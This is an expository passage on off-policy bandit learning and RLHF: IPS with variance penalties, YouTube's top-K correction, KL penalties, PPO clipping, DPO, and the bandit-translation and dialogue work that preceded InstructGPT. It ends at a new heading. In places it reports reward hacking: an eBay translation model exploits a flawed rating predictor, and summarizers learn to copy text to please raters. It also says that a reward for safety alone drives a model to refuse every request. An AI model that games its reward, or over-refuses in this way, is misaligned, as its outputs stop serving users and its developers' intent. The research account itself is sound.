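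Swaminathan and Joachims derive this rule from a guarantee that, with high probability, no policy in a class has a true value that falls below its estimate by more than a certain margin. The margin grows with the variance of the estimate and the richness of the class. *Bayesian Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2018) points out that when the variance is small enough, the margin shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ instead of the usual $1/\sqrt{n}$.

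With 100,000 visits, the memorizing policy has a standard error of only 0.014, so a penalty with $\lambda = 2$ would barely reduce its estimate of 1. The guarantee would still hold, because its margin grows with the richness of the policy class and stays large for a class that can memorize any log. In practice, Swaminathan and Joachims chose $\lambda$ by testing on a quarter of the records, held out from training, which would expose a memorizing policy.

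They tested the method on four standard data sets in which each item can have several labels. A weak classifier, trained on 5 percent of the data, served as the logging policy. It predicted a set of labels for each item, and the learner received the number of wrong labels but not which ones were wrong. The table gives the average number of wrong labels per item on new data.

| Method | Scene | Yeast | TMC | LYRL |
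|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logging policy | 1.543 | 5.547 | 3.445 | 1.463 |
| Capped IPS | 1.193 | 4.635 | 2.808 | 0.921 |
| Capped IPS with variance penalty | 1.168 | 4.480 | 2.197 | 0.918 |
| Training on the correct labels | 0.659 | 2.822 | 1.189 | 0.222 |

The variance penalty helped significantly on all four sets, but the gain was large only on TMC, at 22 percent. Most of the improvement over the logging policy came from capped IPS alone. (With a different optimization method, the gain from the penalty was also large on Scene and LYRL.) The last row shows how much the partial feedback hurt performance.

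When Swaminathan and Joachims made the logging policy less random, the learner still outperformed it as long as some randomness remained. Once there was almost none, the learner only reproduced the logging policy's best guesses. This failure is sensible because a log without exploration provides no grounds for choosing anything else.

### YouTube's off-policy correction

YouTube faced the same problem with millions of possible actions. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (2018) describes one of the models that select candidate videos for YouTube's home page and for the panel beside each video. A separate model then ranks the candidates. Chen, Beutel and colleagues trained the first model with REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning algorithm that makes each recorded choice more probable in proportion to the reward that followed it. The reward reflected what the user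 did over the next 4 to 10 hours, and it was zero if the user didn't click on the recommendation.

REINFORCE assumes that the current policy made the recorded choices, but YouTube's records were hours old and came from several recommenders. Chen and colleagues use a simulation to show what goes wrong. It has ten items with rewards from 1 to 10, and the logging policy shows the worst item 10 times as often as the best. Without a correction, the learned policy picks each item with a probability proportional to its reward times how often the logging policy showed it. The best item then gets 4.5 percent, the same as the worst, and the two middle items get 13.6 percent each.

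The correction multiplies each update by an importance weight, so that the model's parameters move in the direction

$$\min\left(\frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\mu(a \mid x)},\; c\right) R\; \nabla \log \pi(a \mid x)$$

Here $R$ is the reward, $\mu$ is the logging policy, $c$ is the cap, and the last factor is the change in parameters that makes video $a$ more probable. In the simulation, the corrected learner always picks the best item.

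YouTube had no record of the propensities. Chen and colleagues did not control all the recommenders, and some always made the same choice in the same situation. So they trained a second output of the same neural network to predict which video the mixture of recommenders would show, and used its predictions as $\mu$. They also ignored the weights of later recommendations in the same session. Including those weights would remove a small bias, but the product of many weights can be enormous, as it can be for long replies. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) extends the correction to several successive recommendations.

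Chen and colleagues also accounted for users seeing many videos at once. A policy that concentrates on the single best video wastes the other places on the page, so they multiplied each update by $K(1-\pi)^{K-1}$, where $K$ is the number of videos the model picks and $\pi$ is the video's probability. With $K = 16$, this factor is nearly 16 for a very improbable video, 3.3 for one with a probability of 10 percent, and close to zero at 50 percent. Once a video is likely to appear on the page, the algorithm stops promoting it, which leaves room for others.

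They tested each change on live users.

| Change | Time spent watching | Videos viewed |
|---|---|---|
| Training on some randomized recommendations | +0.07% | Not given |
| Importance weights | No significant change | +0.53% |
| Adjustment for several videos at once | +0.85% | −0.16% |
| Raising the cap on weights from 20 to 148 | −0.52% | Not given |

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns against adding these figures up, because each improved system became the baseline for the next test. The importance weights nearly tripled the share of nominations from outside the most popular videos. It is less clear that users benefited. Chen and colleagues take the extra videos viewed as a sign of more enjoyment, but total viewing time stayed the same, so people spent slightly less time on each video. The result for the cap is easier to interpret. People watched less with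 a looser cap, which let the model favor a few rarely shown videos that had happened to do well.

### RLHF's penalty for leaving the reference model

RLHF usually restrains the search with a KL penalty, which researchers had already tried on dialogue systems. The language model $\pi$ learns to maximize

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\, r(x,y) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) \Big], \qquad \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

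where $r$ is the reward model's score and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, typically a frozen copy of the language model from before reinforcement learning. The number $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from it. The best possible policy has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Here $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving the equation for $r$ and substituting the result into the objective gives $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$ for each prompt. The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum.

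Suppose a prompt has two possible replies. The reference model gives the usual reply with probability 0.9 and a better one with probability 0.1, and the reward model scores them 0 and 1.

| $\beta$ | Probability of the better reply | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 45% | 0.41 |
| 0.2 | 94% | 1.96 |
| 0.1 | 99.96% | 2.30 |

At $\beta = 0.5$ the optimal model still gives the worse reply more than half the time, even though the reward model clearly scores the better reply higher. At $\beta = 0.1$ it almost never gives the worse reply.

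Suppose the reference model would also write a certain piece of gibberish once in a billion times, and the reward model mistakenly scores it 2. At $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal model writes it about once in 4,500 replies. At $\beta = 0.05$, it writes it 83 percent of the time. The two replies are equally likely at a $\beta$ of about 0.054. The penalty therefore protects well against errors in the reward model up to a certain size, then quite suddenly stops working.

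In *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) give a reason for the KL penalty that applies even if the reward has no errors. A model that only maximizes a reward for safety tends to refuse every request. The optimal policy in an ordinary contextual bandit always picks the best action, but Xiong and colleagues point out that the KL penalty makes the optimal policy random, which suits a model that should write varied text.

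The formula for the optimum also led to a simpler training method, direct preference optimization (DPO). Solving for the reward gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z$, and the last term cancels in a comparison of two replies to the same prompt. In the example with $\beta = 0.5$, the better reply gets $0.5 \log(0.451/0.1) = 0.75$ and the usual one gets $0.5 \log(0.549/0.9) = -0.25$, which recovers the gap of 1. A developer can therefore use the language model's own probabilities in place of a separate reward model and fit them directly to the raters' comparisons.

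### The two penalties compared

Both penalties depend on the ratio between the new policy's probabilities and those of an older policy, which is the logging policy in IPS and the reference model in RLHF. The reference model may also have written many of the replies that raters compared, as was roughly true of InstructGPT. The penalties are easiest to compare when the logging policy and the reference model are the same.

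Suppose a new policy always takes the same action, and every reward is 1. The table shows the KL divergence and the standard error of the IPS estimate, which the variance penalty uses. It leaves out the cap on the weights.

| Action's probability under the old policy | KL divergence | Standard error, 1,000 records | Standard error, 100,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.03 | 0.003 |
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 0.09 | 0.009 |
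| 0.001 | 6.9 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The standard error rises much more steeply than the KL divergence as the action becomes rarer. It also falls by a factor of 10 when there are 100 times as many records, while the KL divergence stays the same. The variance penalty therefore measures the uncertainty in evaluating a policy from the log, and it shrinks towards zero as records accumulate. The KL penalty measures how much the new model differs from the original, and collecting more ratings of the outputs where they differ does not reduce it.

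This makes sense for a language model. The reference model can write grammatical sentences in many styles and contains a great deal of knowledge that raters' comparisons don't test. A developer would want to keep these abilities even if the reward model were perfect for everything else. A news site has no similar reason to stay close to last week's policy. Chen and colleagues say that methods that allow only small policy changes do not suit recommendations, because videos and users' behavior change too quickly. They tried a KL penalty for moving away from the logging policy, but it brought no improvement beyond what the cap had achieved.

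When the reference model wrote the replies that raters compared, the KL penalty also partly serves the same purpose as the variance penalty. It keeps the language model's output close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, where the reward model's scores are most reliable. But the KL penalty doesn't measure reliability, so it discourages even changes that strong evidence supports.

### PPO's clipped ratio

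PPO has a second restraint, which acts on each token's importance weight $\rho$, its present probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the reply. The algorithm maximizes

$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A\big)$$

where $A$, the advantage, estimates how much better the token was than the average choice at that point, and the clip function keeps $\rho$ within the stated range.

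Suppose $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and a token had a probability of 10 percent. If its advantage is positive, PPO raises the probability, but above 12 percent the objective is flat and the token no longer affects the update. If its advantage is negative, PPO lowers the probability, and the objective is flat below 8 percent. As Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the limit applies only to movement in the intended direction. If updates for other tokens have raised the probability of a token with a negative advantage to 15 percent, the limit doesn't apply and PPO still pushes the probability down.

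Clipping this ratio has the same cautious effect as capping weights in a bandit log. With clipping, as with the cap in Swaminathan and Joachims's objective, the learner gets no further credit for making an apparently good action more probable beyond some limit. At YouTube, a capped weight still promotes the video, but less strongly. PPO also uses only each token's own ratio and ignores those of the surrounding tokens, much as YouTube ignored later recommendations.

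The two limits have different purposes. YouTube's cap of 20 let the policy move a long way from the logging policy and only prevented a few records from dominating the update. PPO's limit of 1.2 prevents the policy from moving far before it has written new replies. Lambert says that developers commonly take one to four steps on each batch of replies before updating the old policy, which is the comparison point for the limit. A token whose probability rises by 20 percent per batch therefore goes from 10 percent to 62 percent in ten batches without exceeding the limit. PPO's clipping limits how fast the policy changes, and only the KL penalty, which uses a fixed reference model, limits how far it moves overall.

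Clipping each token separately can also discard useful information. A rare token that begins an important step of reasoning may leave the permitted range early and then stop contributing. Group Sequence Policy Optimization, a newer method that Lambert describes, uses one ratio for the whole reply, the geometric mean of the token ratios. In the earlier example of 100 tokens that each become 10 percent more likely, the geometric mean is 1.1, while the product is about 13,800. The geometric mean is far more stable, but it is not the weight that would make an IPS estimate unbiased.

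Lambert also reports that KL penalties have become less common as training has shifted to problems with checkable answers, and that many developers turn them off. A program that checks the answer to a mathematics problem is less likely than a reward model to overrate a reply, so there is less need for the penalty.

### RLHF as a bandit problem with a KL penalty

Xiong and colleagues model RLHF as a contextual bandit with a KL penalty. They assume that raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features of the prompt and reply. Under these assumptions, they prove that a learner can do well with a fixed set of comparisons if it uses a deliberately low estimate of the reward where data are scarce. They also show that collecting new comparisons during training helps. In experiments with real language models, their methods did better than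 DPO on a fixed data set.

The low estimate is the same idea as the variance penalty. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) cites counterfactual risk minimization, from the bandit literature, as an earlier use of this kind of pessimism. It proves that a pessimistic learner needs data covering only what the best policy would do, rather than everything any policy might do.

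In Xiong and colleagues' analysis, the learner needs a number of comparisons proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$ to get within $\epsilon$ of the best possible value. This is the same rate as in an ordinary bandit problem, so the analysis did not show that the KL penalty speeds up learning. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) reduced the requirement to $1/\epsilon$ for small $\epsilon$. Getting ten times closer to the optimum then takes 10 times as much data instead of 100 times.

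This is because small errors in the reward lower the objective very little when the policy changes smoothly. In the example with $\beta = 0.5$, suppose the reward model scores the better reply 0.9 instead of 1. The model will then write it 40 percent of the time instead of 45 percent, and the objective falls by 0.0024. With half that error, it falls by 0.0006, a quarter as much. In an ordinary bandit problem, a small error can make the learner switch completely from the best action to a slightly worse one, and ruling that out takes more data.

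Their result also requires that the reference model's replies be varied enough to reveal errors in the reward. They propose collecting data in two stages, first from the reference model and then from an improved policy, with no deliberate exploration. With this scheme, poor coverage adds to the number of samples needed but does not multiply it.

### When greedy sampling is enough

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, removed the allowance for uncertainty altogether. Their learner fits a reward model to the comparisons so far by maximum likelihood, computes the policy that would be optimal if that model were right, and samples a reply from that policy. It compares this reply with one from the reference model, adds the result to its data and repeats. The regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

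In Hsu's example of the news page, a greedy learner never showed adults the sports article they would all have clicked on. The KL penalty prevents this. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the optimal policy for any reward model gives each reply at least $e^{-1/\beta}$ times its probability under the reference model. Suppose there are two replies, and the reference model writes the better one 10 percent of the time. If the learner mistakenly scores the better reply 0 and the usual one 1, it will still write the better reply 1.5 percent of the time at $\beta = 0.5$, which is enough to discover the mistake. At $\beta = 0.1$, it will write the better reply only about once in 200,000 replies.

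The penalty therefore has to be fairly strong. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (Wang, Hong and Wang, 2026) compares greedy sampling with an algorithm that adds a bonus for uncertainty, like an upper confidence bound. The guarantee for greedy sampling contains the factor $e^{2/\beta}$, which grows rapidly as the penalty weakens, from 7.4 at $\beta = 1$ to 55 at $\beta = 0.5$ and 485 million at $\beta = 0.1$. The guarantee for the algorithm with the bonus has no such factor, but depends on how complicated the possible reward functions are. Greedy sampling has the better guarantee only when the penalty is strong.

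A small simulation with three contexts, three actions and five candidate reward functions showed the same pattern. Greedy sampling had much lower regret than the algorithm with the bonus under strong and moderate penalties, but the algorithm with the bonus overtook it as the penalty weakened. Wu and colleagues had found little difference between greedy and optimistic methods in their own simulations, with six actions and $\beta = 1$. Neither experiment involved a language model, and real reward models do not confine their scores to between 0 and 1, so these values of $\beta$ can't be applied directly to language models.

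Both papers assume that the true reward or preference function is among the candidates the learner considers, and that the learner can compute the optimal policy exactly, though real training only approximates it. If raters consistently prefer longer replies, the "true" reward in these proofs includes that preference, and a more efficient algorithm will learn it sooner. The proofs also treat every prompt as an independent draw, so a reply cannot change what a user asks or likes later.

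The definition of success is more limiting than any of these assumptions. Regret here measures how far a policy falls short of the best one after subtracting the KL penalty from reward, so at $\beta = 1$ a model that gives the better reply only 23 percent of the time has no regret. If an excellent reply has a probability of one in a billion under the reference model, the optimal policy at $\beta = 1$ writes it at most 2.7 times in a billion, and a learner that never finds it loses almost nothing by this measure. Greedy sampling is enough to improve on what the reference model already tends to write, but these results give no reason to expect it to discover anything very different.

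## From choosing an item to writing a reply

Editors supply the articles a news site chooses from, but a language model has to compose its own action. Greedy sampling therefore depends on what the model can already write, and several of the bandit methods that worked for Yahoo and MSN no longer apply.

### What changes when the action is a text

LinUCB scores every article in the pool, but there are far too many possible replies to list. Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, calculate that with a vocabulary of 50,000, a 20-word sentence has about $10^{94}$ possible translations, of which the system can try only one.

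A system that can't list its options can still draw a sample from a model and then adjust the model. REINFORCE, the algorithm YouTube used, does this. For a prompt $x$ and a sampled reply of $T$ tokens, it moves the model's parameters in the direction

$$(R - b) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $R$ is the reward and $b$ is a baseline, such as the average reward so far. If the reply did better than the baseline, all of its tokens become more probable.

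If a translation with 19 good words and one mistake gets an above-average rating, the update reinforces the mistake along with the good words. Researchers call the problem of dividing one reward among many decisions credit assignment. A bandit that picks articles avoids this problem because each click belongs to one choice.

More samples eventually sort the words out, but slowly. Suppose each of 20 words is right 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, and the rating is the share of words that are right. Getting one particular word right raises the rating by 0.05, while luck with the other 19 typically shifts it by about 0.09. A learner would need about 76 ratings of the same sentence before the benefit of the right word reached two standard errors. For a text of 200 words it would need about 800. (Real models need fewer, because they transfer what they learn between sentences.)

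Nguyen and colleagues reduce the noise with a critic, a second network that predicts the final rating from the source sentence and the words written so far. At each word, they subtract this prediction from the reward. This removes the effect of a difficult sentence and of luck with earlier words, but not of luck with later ones. To train InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues used a similar network, initialized from the reward model.

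Exploration depends even more on the starting model. If a model gets each word of a 20-word translation right 95 percent of the time, 36 percent of its translations are entirely right. At 80 percent accuracy, about one in 87 is right, and at 50 percent, about one in a million. Ratings that give partial credit make learning easier, but only if some samples are at least partly right. A cleverer bandit algorithm doesn't help much, because an upper confidence bound would favor untried strings of words, nearly all of which are nonsense.

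Pretraining on large amounts of text therefore supplies a language model with options worth trying, as the editors did for Yahoo. It also teaches the reward model the language, so that the reward model can use the comparisons to learn what people prefer. This suggests that the lack of good pretrained models delayed RLHF more than any missing bandit algorithm did. REINFORCE dates from 1992, and by 2015 researchers were applying bandit feedback to language, in experiments that are a reasonable test of this claim.

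### Translation as a bandit problem

Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy (2016), in *Bandit Structured Prediction for Learning from Partial Feedback in Statistical Machine Translation*, drew an analogy between machine translation and online advertising. An advertiser can't expect more than a click from a user, and similarly, a reader can rate a translation far more easily than correct it. They cite Langford and Zhang, but note that such methods treat every action as a separate class, which is impractical when there are exponentially many outputs. Their own algorithm samples a translation, observes a loss that measures how bad it is, and shifts the model's weights away from that translation's features in proportion to the loss.

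They tested it on a French-to-English system built from the proceedings of the European Parliament, which they wanted to adapt to news commentary. The ratings came not from users but from BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation, and the learner received only the score. The original system scored 25.8 on news, and a version tuned on news with full access to human translations scored 28.5. Bandit learning reached 27.1, a little under half of the possible improvement. A dueling bandit, which got two scores per sentence instead of one, reached 27.3.

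This was still closer to choosing an item than to writing. For each sentence, the old system supplied its 5,000 best translations, and the learner adjusted the 15 weights that ranked them. The learner made 100 passes over 43,194 sentences, which required about 4.3 million simulated ratings. No group of real users would provide that many ratings to tune 15 weights.

The following year, *Bandit Structured Prediction for Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Learning* (2017) extended the approach to neural networks that write a translation word by word. *A Shared Task on Bandit Learning for Machine Translation* (2017) described a public competition in which systems translated product descriptions and learned from the scores they received.

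Nguyen and colleagues tested whether such a system could learn from ratings as unreliable as people's. They again started from BLEU, but rounded the scores like star ratings, made some simulated raters harsh or generous, and added random variation. They based the variation on 7,200 sentences that several people had rated. One person could easily give anything from 20 to 80 to a translation that averaged 50 out of 100. With this much variation, the gain from learning fell by about 30 percent. Even ratings of only 0 or 1 improved the models.

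They also varied how well the model could translate at the start. The fully trained model had made about ten passes over some 190,000 translated sentences, and the weak one had made only one. The table shows BLEU scores on new sentences with noise-free ratings. The last column shows the gain when the model saw human translations of the same sentences instead of ratings.

| Starting model | Score at start | Gain from ratings | Gain from human translations |
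|---|---|---|---|
| German, fully trained | 24.9 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| German, weak | 19.6 | 1.6 | 3.9 |
| Chinese, fully trained | 13.7 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Chinese, weak | 9.3 | 0.9 | 2.3 |

For a weak model, ratings were a poor substitute for more supervised training. The weak German model ended at 21.2, well below where the fully trained one began. However, on the sentences used for the ratings, the weak model improved by 7.1 points and the fully trained one by only 2.8, although theory suggests that this kind of learner should get stuck after a poor start. But more than 95 percent of those sentences had also appeared in the supervised training, and all of the models had some training before the ratings.

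### What eBay's star ratings could not teach

In *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018) replaced the simulated ratings with real ones. eBay's Spanish site showed machine translations of English product titles. Users who moved the mouse over a title saw the original and could then rate the translation from one to five stars. The researchers had 148,000 ratings of 69,412 titles, half of which had five stars.

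They first checked whether the stars measured translation quality. Three bilingual annotators rated 1,000 of the titles again, and their average ratings did not correlate with the users' (−0.05). The annotators also barely agreed with each other, scoring 0.12 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Three other annotators reviewed 2,000 of the users' ratings and accepted only 42 percent. Users gave one star, for example, to a title for bean seeds that the annotators rated 4.66. Users may have been rating the photograph, the product or their experience with the seller.

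The log was also difficult to learn from because eBay's system, like most commercial ones, always showed the translation it ranked highest, so the log contained no exploration. Kreutzer and colleagues used versions of self-normalized weighting and the doubly robust estimator that earlier researchers had adapted for such logs. The table shows the results for a translation model that had never been trained on product titles.

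| Training | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 28.4 |
| Bandit learning from the stars | 28.2 |
| Bandit learning from random stars | 28.2 |
| Doubly robust learning from the stars | 28.4 |
| Imitating all the logged translations | 34.5 |
| Imitating only five-star translations | 34.4 |
| Imitating a random sample of the same size | 34.2 |

The real star ratings were no more useful than random ones. The log was still very useful because it contained thousands of translated product titles, whatever their ratings. This supports the view that exposure to relevant text matters more than the learning algorithm. It also shows that a good starting model can't compensate for a meaningless reward.

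The doubly robust method needed a model to predict users' ratings, in effect an early reward model. Its predictions had a correlation of only 0.12 with their actual star ratings. The same kind of network reached 0.88 when it learned to predict BLEU, so the problem was mainly the ratings. Training the translation system against the predicted ratings raised them by 1.5 points from 53.9 but did not improve the BLEU score. This was reward hacking on a small scale, caused by the reward model overrating translations with serious errors.

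The model learned more from search behavior. When a Spanish speaker searched eBay, the site translated the query into English, found matching products and translated their titles into Spanish. The researchers took a click on a title as evidence that the user wanted that product, and rewarded words in the translated title that also appeared in the original query. For example, someone who wanted a bicycle lock typed "candado", but the translated title used "cerradura", another Spanish word for a lock, so the reward favored "candado".

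This reward applies to individual words, so it largely avoids the credit assignment problem. With 164,065 logged searches, the model's score for matching users' queries rose from 46.0 to 68.1, compared with 63.2 from imitating the logged translations alone. The BLEU score rose to 34.5, only 0.13 points higher than with imitation alone, so the feedback mostly taught the model its users' vocabulary. The researchers also had to keep imitation in the training, because otherwise the model would have learned to write only the words of the query.

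### Dialogue trained on users' reactions

Conversation lacks the fairly clear standard of quality that translation has. In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) tried to infer one from how people respond. They put more than 40 small dialogue models on a website and collected 14,232 pairs of user messages and replies over several months. From this log they calculated rewards for cheerful responses, long conversations, the number of words people typed, and laughter, which they measured by counting each "ha". They also rewarded the model for asking questions.

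Unlike a contextual bandit, their method estimated the value of each word from all the rewards that might follow, including the user's reactions in later turns. It also learned entirely from the old log, so new reactions could not correct its overestimates. The researchers therefore added a KL penalty for diverging from a pretrained dialogue model.

Without the penalty, the model asked a question in every turn and always used the maximum of 30 tokens, producing phrases such as "where did you say to me?" With the penalty, it stayed mostly fluent and became more polite and cheerful. Ninety people chatted with the models and rated them on five seven-point scales. The best model with the penalty averaged 14.7 points out of a possible 35, and the best without it averaged 11.9.

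In a footnote, Jaques and colleagues report that their trained models drew more positive reactions than the pretrained model they started from, but people did not rate their quality any higher. They think the rewards did not fully capture what makes a good conversation. As at eBay, the starting model kept the output sensible, but the feedback did not improve it by an independent standard.

Users could also vote on individual replies, but they rarely did, even when instructed to. A model trained on these votes scored 13.0, compared with 15.4 for one trained on the sentiment of users' messages. Each score has a margin of error of about 1.5 points, so the difference is uncertain. The researchers concluded that collecting implicit signals is a more scalable way to get feedback than asking people for judgments.

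### A better writer and paid judges

OpenAI reached the opposite conclusion about judgments in the same year. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) started from GPT-2, which wrote much better text than the dialogue models, and hired raters through Scale AI. The raters chose the best of four continuations of a passage from a book, and their choices were used to train one model to write cheerfully and another to write descriptively. Raters preferred the models trained on only 5,000 choices to the original model 86 to 88 percent of the time, and training on 20,000 choices produced no clear further improvement.

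The raters judged only the style, and Ziegler and colleagues relied on the KL penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. The model's ability to write therefore came from pretraining rather than from the ratings. This is the best evidence here that pretraining mattered, although the study also differed from the eBay one in using paid raters, comparisons instead of star ratings, and a reward model built from GPT-2.

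In the same study, Ziegler and colleagues used 60,000 human judgments to train models to summarize, and despite pretraining, the models learned to copy. They copied whole sentences 71 percent of the time for Reddit posts and 98 percent of the time for news articles. Raters preferred these summaries to ones written by people in 96 percent of cases for Reddit and 84 percent for news, but they liked the first three sentences of the text even better. Raters had instructions to penalize errors but none about copying, and they could quickly confirm that a sentence was accurate by checking that it had been copied.

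None of these experiments suggests that a better exploration rule would have made a large difference. The main obstacles were weak starting models and rewards that measured the wrong thing. Pretraining removed the first obstacle, but fixing the rewards still depended on choosing whom to ask for feedback and what to ask them.

### What the RLHF papers cite

The similarities between bandit learning and RLHF might come from borrowing, from shared earlier work, or from independent solutions to the same problem. The papers' accounts of their origins give some evidence about which explanations apply.

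In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted to train simulated robots and game-playing programs for goals that are hard to express as a formula, such as doing a backflip. A person watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and chose the better clip in each pair, and a reward model learned from the choices. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to make. Christiano and colleagues say they follow the basic approach of earlier work by Akrour and colleagues on learning from preferences, and collect comparisons much as Wilson and colleagues did. They cite work on reinforcement learning, robotics and imitation, but none on bandits or clicks.

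Unlike InstructGPT's, their reward model scored every moment of a clip and added up the scores, so it learned which movements deserved credit. The robot's actions also determined what it faced next. The problem took the form of a bandit problem only when OpenAI moved to language and gave each complete text a single score.

Other researchers describe the same origins. The Atari follow-up, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), groups its approach with methods that learn from demonstrations, feedback on behavior and preferences between clips. A survey, *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), describes both papers as extending earlier preference-based methods to deep reinforcement learning.

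Ziegler and colleagues published their language experiments in 2019. They mention Nguyen and colleagues' simulated ratings and the eBay study, and they credit Jaques and colleagues for the KL penalty. Their review of earlier research does not discuss bandits or clicks as such. Ouyang and colleagues then took their method, including the reward model's loss function and the reinforcement learning stage, from Ziegler and colleagues and from a 2020 OpenAI summarization project led by Stiennon. They say that the summarization work was "influenced by" studies in other domains, among them Jaques and colleagues on dialogue, Kreutzer and colleagues on translation, and Lawrence and Riezler on semantic parsing.

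So the published record connects learning from clicks to InstructGPT, but only weakly. Kreutzer and colleagues cite Bottou and colleagues on advertising, and build on the doubly robust estimator and on Swaminathan and Joachims's self-normalization. Daumé, who worked on the simulated translation ratings, had written a 2015 paper with Alekh Agarwal and Langford, two of the Decision Service's developers. But in the InstructGPT paper, Ouyang and colleagues list about ten influences in one sentence without saying what they took from any of them.

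| Part of RLHF | Earlier work its developers name | Counterpart in click learning |
|---|---|---|
| Learning a reward from comparisons | Preference-based reinforcement learning | Joachims's search engine, dueling bandits |
| Choosing informative comparisons | Active reward learning in robotics | UCB, Thompson sampling |
| KL penalty | Jaques and colleagues, who took it from control theory | Variance penalty |
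| Human judgments as a reward for text | Dialogue, translation and semantic parsing | Bandit structured prediction |

Only the last row shows a clear link to the bandit literature. The first three look like independent parallels. (Christiano and colleagues selected comparisons on which several reward models disagreed, and found that this sometimes made the results worse.)

Some of the remaining similarities come from shared sources. Nguyen and colleagues and Christiano and colleagues posted their papers within about a month of each other in 2017, and both used an actor-critic algorithm that Mnih and colleagues had published the year before. Bandit research also borrowed from reinforcement learning. Karampatziakis and colleagues advise training a bandit with a penalty for moving away from the logging policy, which increased their effective sample size up to fivefold. They credit a 2015 paper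 by Schulman and colleagues, and Schulman later co-wrote the InstructGPT paper.

A missing citation doesn't prove that researchers were unaware of the work. Leike certainly knew of the news-recommendation literature by 2020, when he and Krueger cited Yahoo's work, but the main parts of RLHF were already in place by then.

### Would another group have built it?

RLHF can be read as a contextual bandit problem with a new kind of action. Nguyen and colleagues come close to saying this when they define their problem as an extension of contextual bandits and, in their abstract, call translation "a natural candidate problem for reinforcement learning from human feedback". Xiong and colleagues treat RLHF the same way in their theory. RLHF can also be read as a separate line of research that began with preference-based control and robotics, which is how Christiano and colleagues, the 2019 survey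 and Ouyang and colleagues describe its history. The first reading describes the mathematics of RLHF, so it is compatible with the second, which the citations favor as an account of RLHF's origins.

What would have happened without OpenAI depends on how much RLHF owed to bandit research. If RLHF was mainly bandit learning applied to text, then by 2017 several groups had the formulation and a workable algorithm, and one of them would probably have combined these with a strong language model soon after such models appeared. If it depended on a separate line of research, fewer people could have built it. Christiano and colleagues were motivated partly by concern that AI systems might pursue goals that differ from ours, and an online shop had little reason to share that concern.

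There is good evidence that part of RLHF would have arrived anyway. Ziegler and colleagues report that, in concurrent work in 2019, Böhm and colleagues learned a reward from human evaluations of summaries and optimized it with reinforcement learning, which is the combination central to RLHF.

The researchers closest to the bandit tradition, however, still looked to users for feedback. After finding that star ratings were useless, Kreutzer and colleagues planned to learn from batches of user behavior. Jaques and colleagues also preferred signals that required no effort from users. Neither group proposed hiring people to compare thousands of outputs, although Christiano and colleagues had calculated that this could be cheap, at least for games. At the US minimum wage, 5,000 comparisons cost about $36, and the computing for the same experiment cost about $25.

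Microsoft's support bot is an even clearer case, because it still chose from topics and solutions that people had written, although by 2021 it had millions of daily users, neural networks and a team experienced with bandits. *Contextual Bandit Applications in a Customer Support Bot* (Sajeev, Huang and colleagues, 2021) reports that bandit learning increased the share of problems resolved by more than 12 percent and reduced transfers to human agents by more than 4 percent. The team hoped eventually to have one learning system run the whole conversation, but thought this would take far more data and had set credit assignment aside. They also had to consider the consequences of bad advice, which is a sensible reason to keep to approved answers.

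Without OpenAI, someone would therefore probably still have trained a language model on a reward learned from human feedback by about 2020, at least for narrow tasks such as summarization. A general assistant like InstructGPT is less certain, because it required a very large pretrained model, prompts from real customers and a willingness to pay people to judge almost any kind of writing, none of which came from expertise in bandits.

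## Language models that learn from their own users

InstructGPT's rewards came from about 40 contractors. Chat assistants now have hundreds of millions of users, so their developers can collect free reactions from the people the output was for, as Yahoo and MSN always could. Since 2024 several companies have added such reactions to RLHF or used them in place of raters' comparisons. The simplest example comes from advertising, where clicks were already the usual measure of success.

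### Advertisements written for clicks

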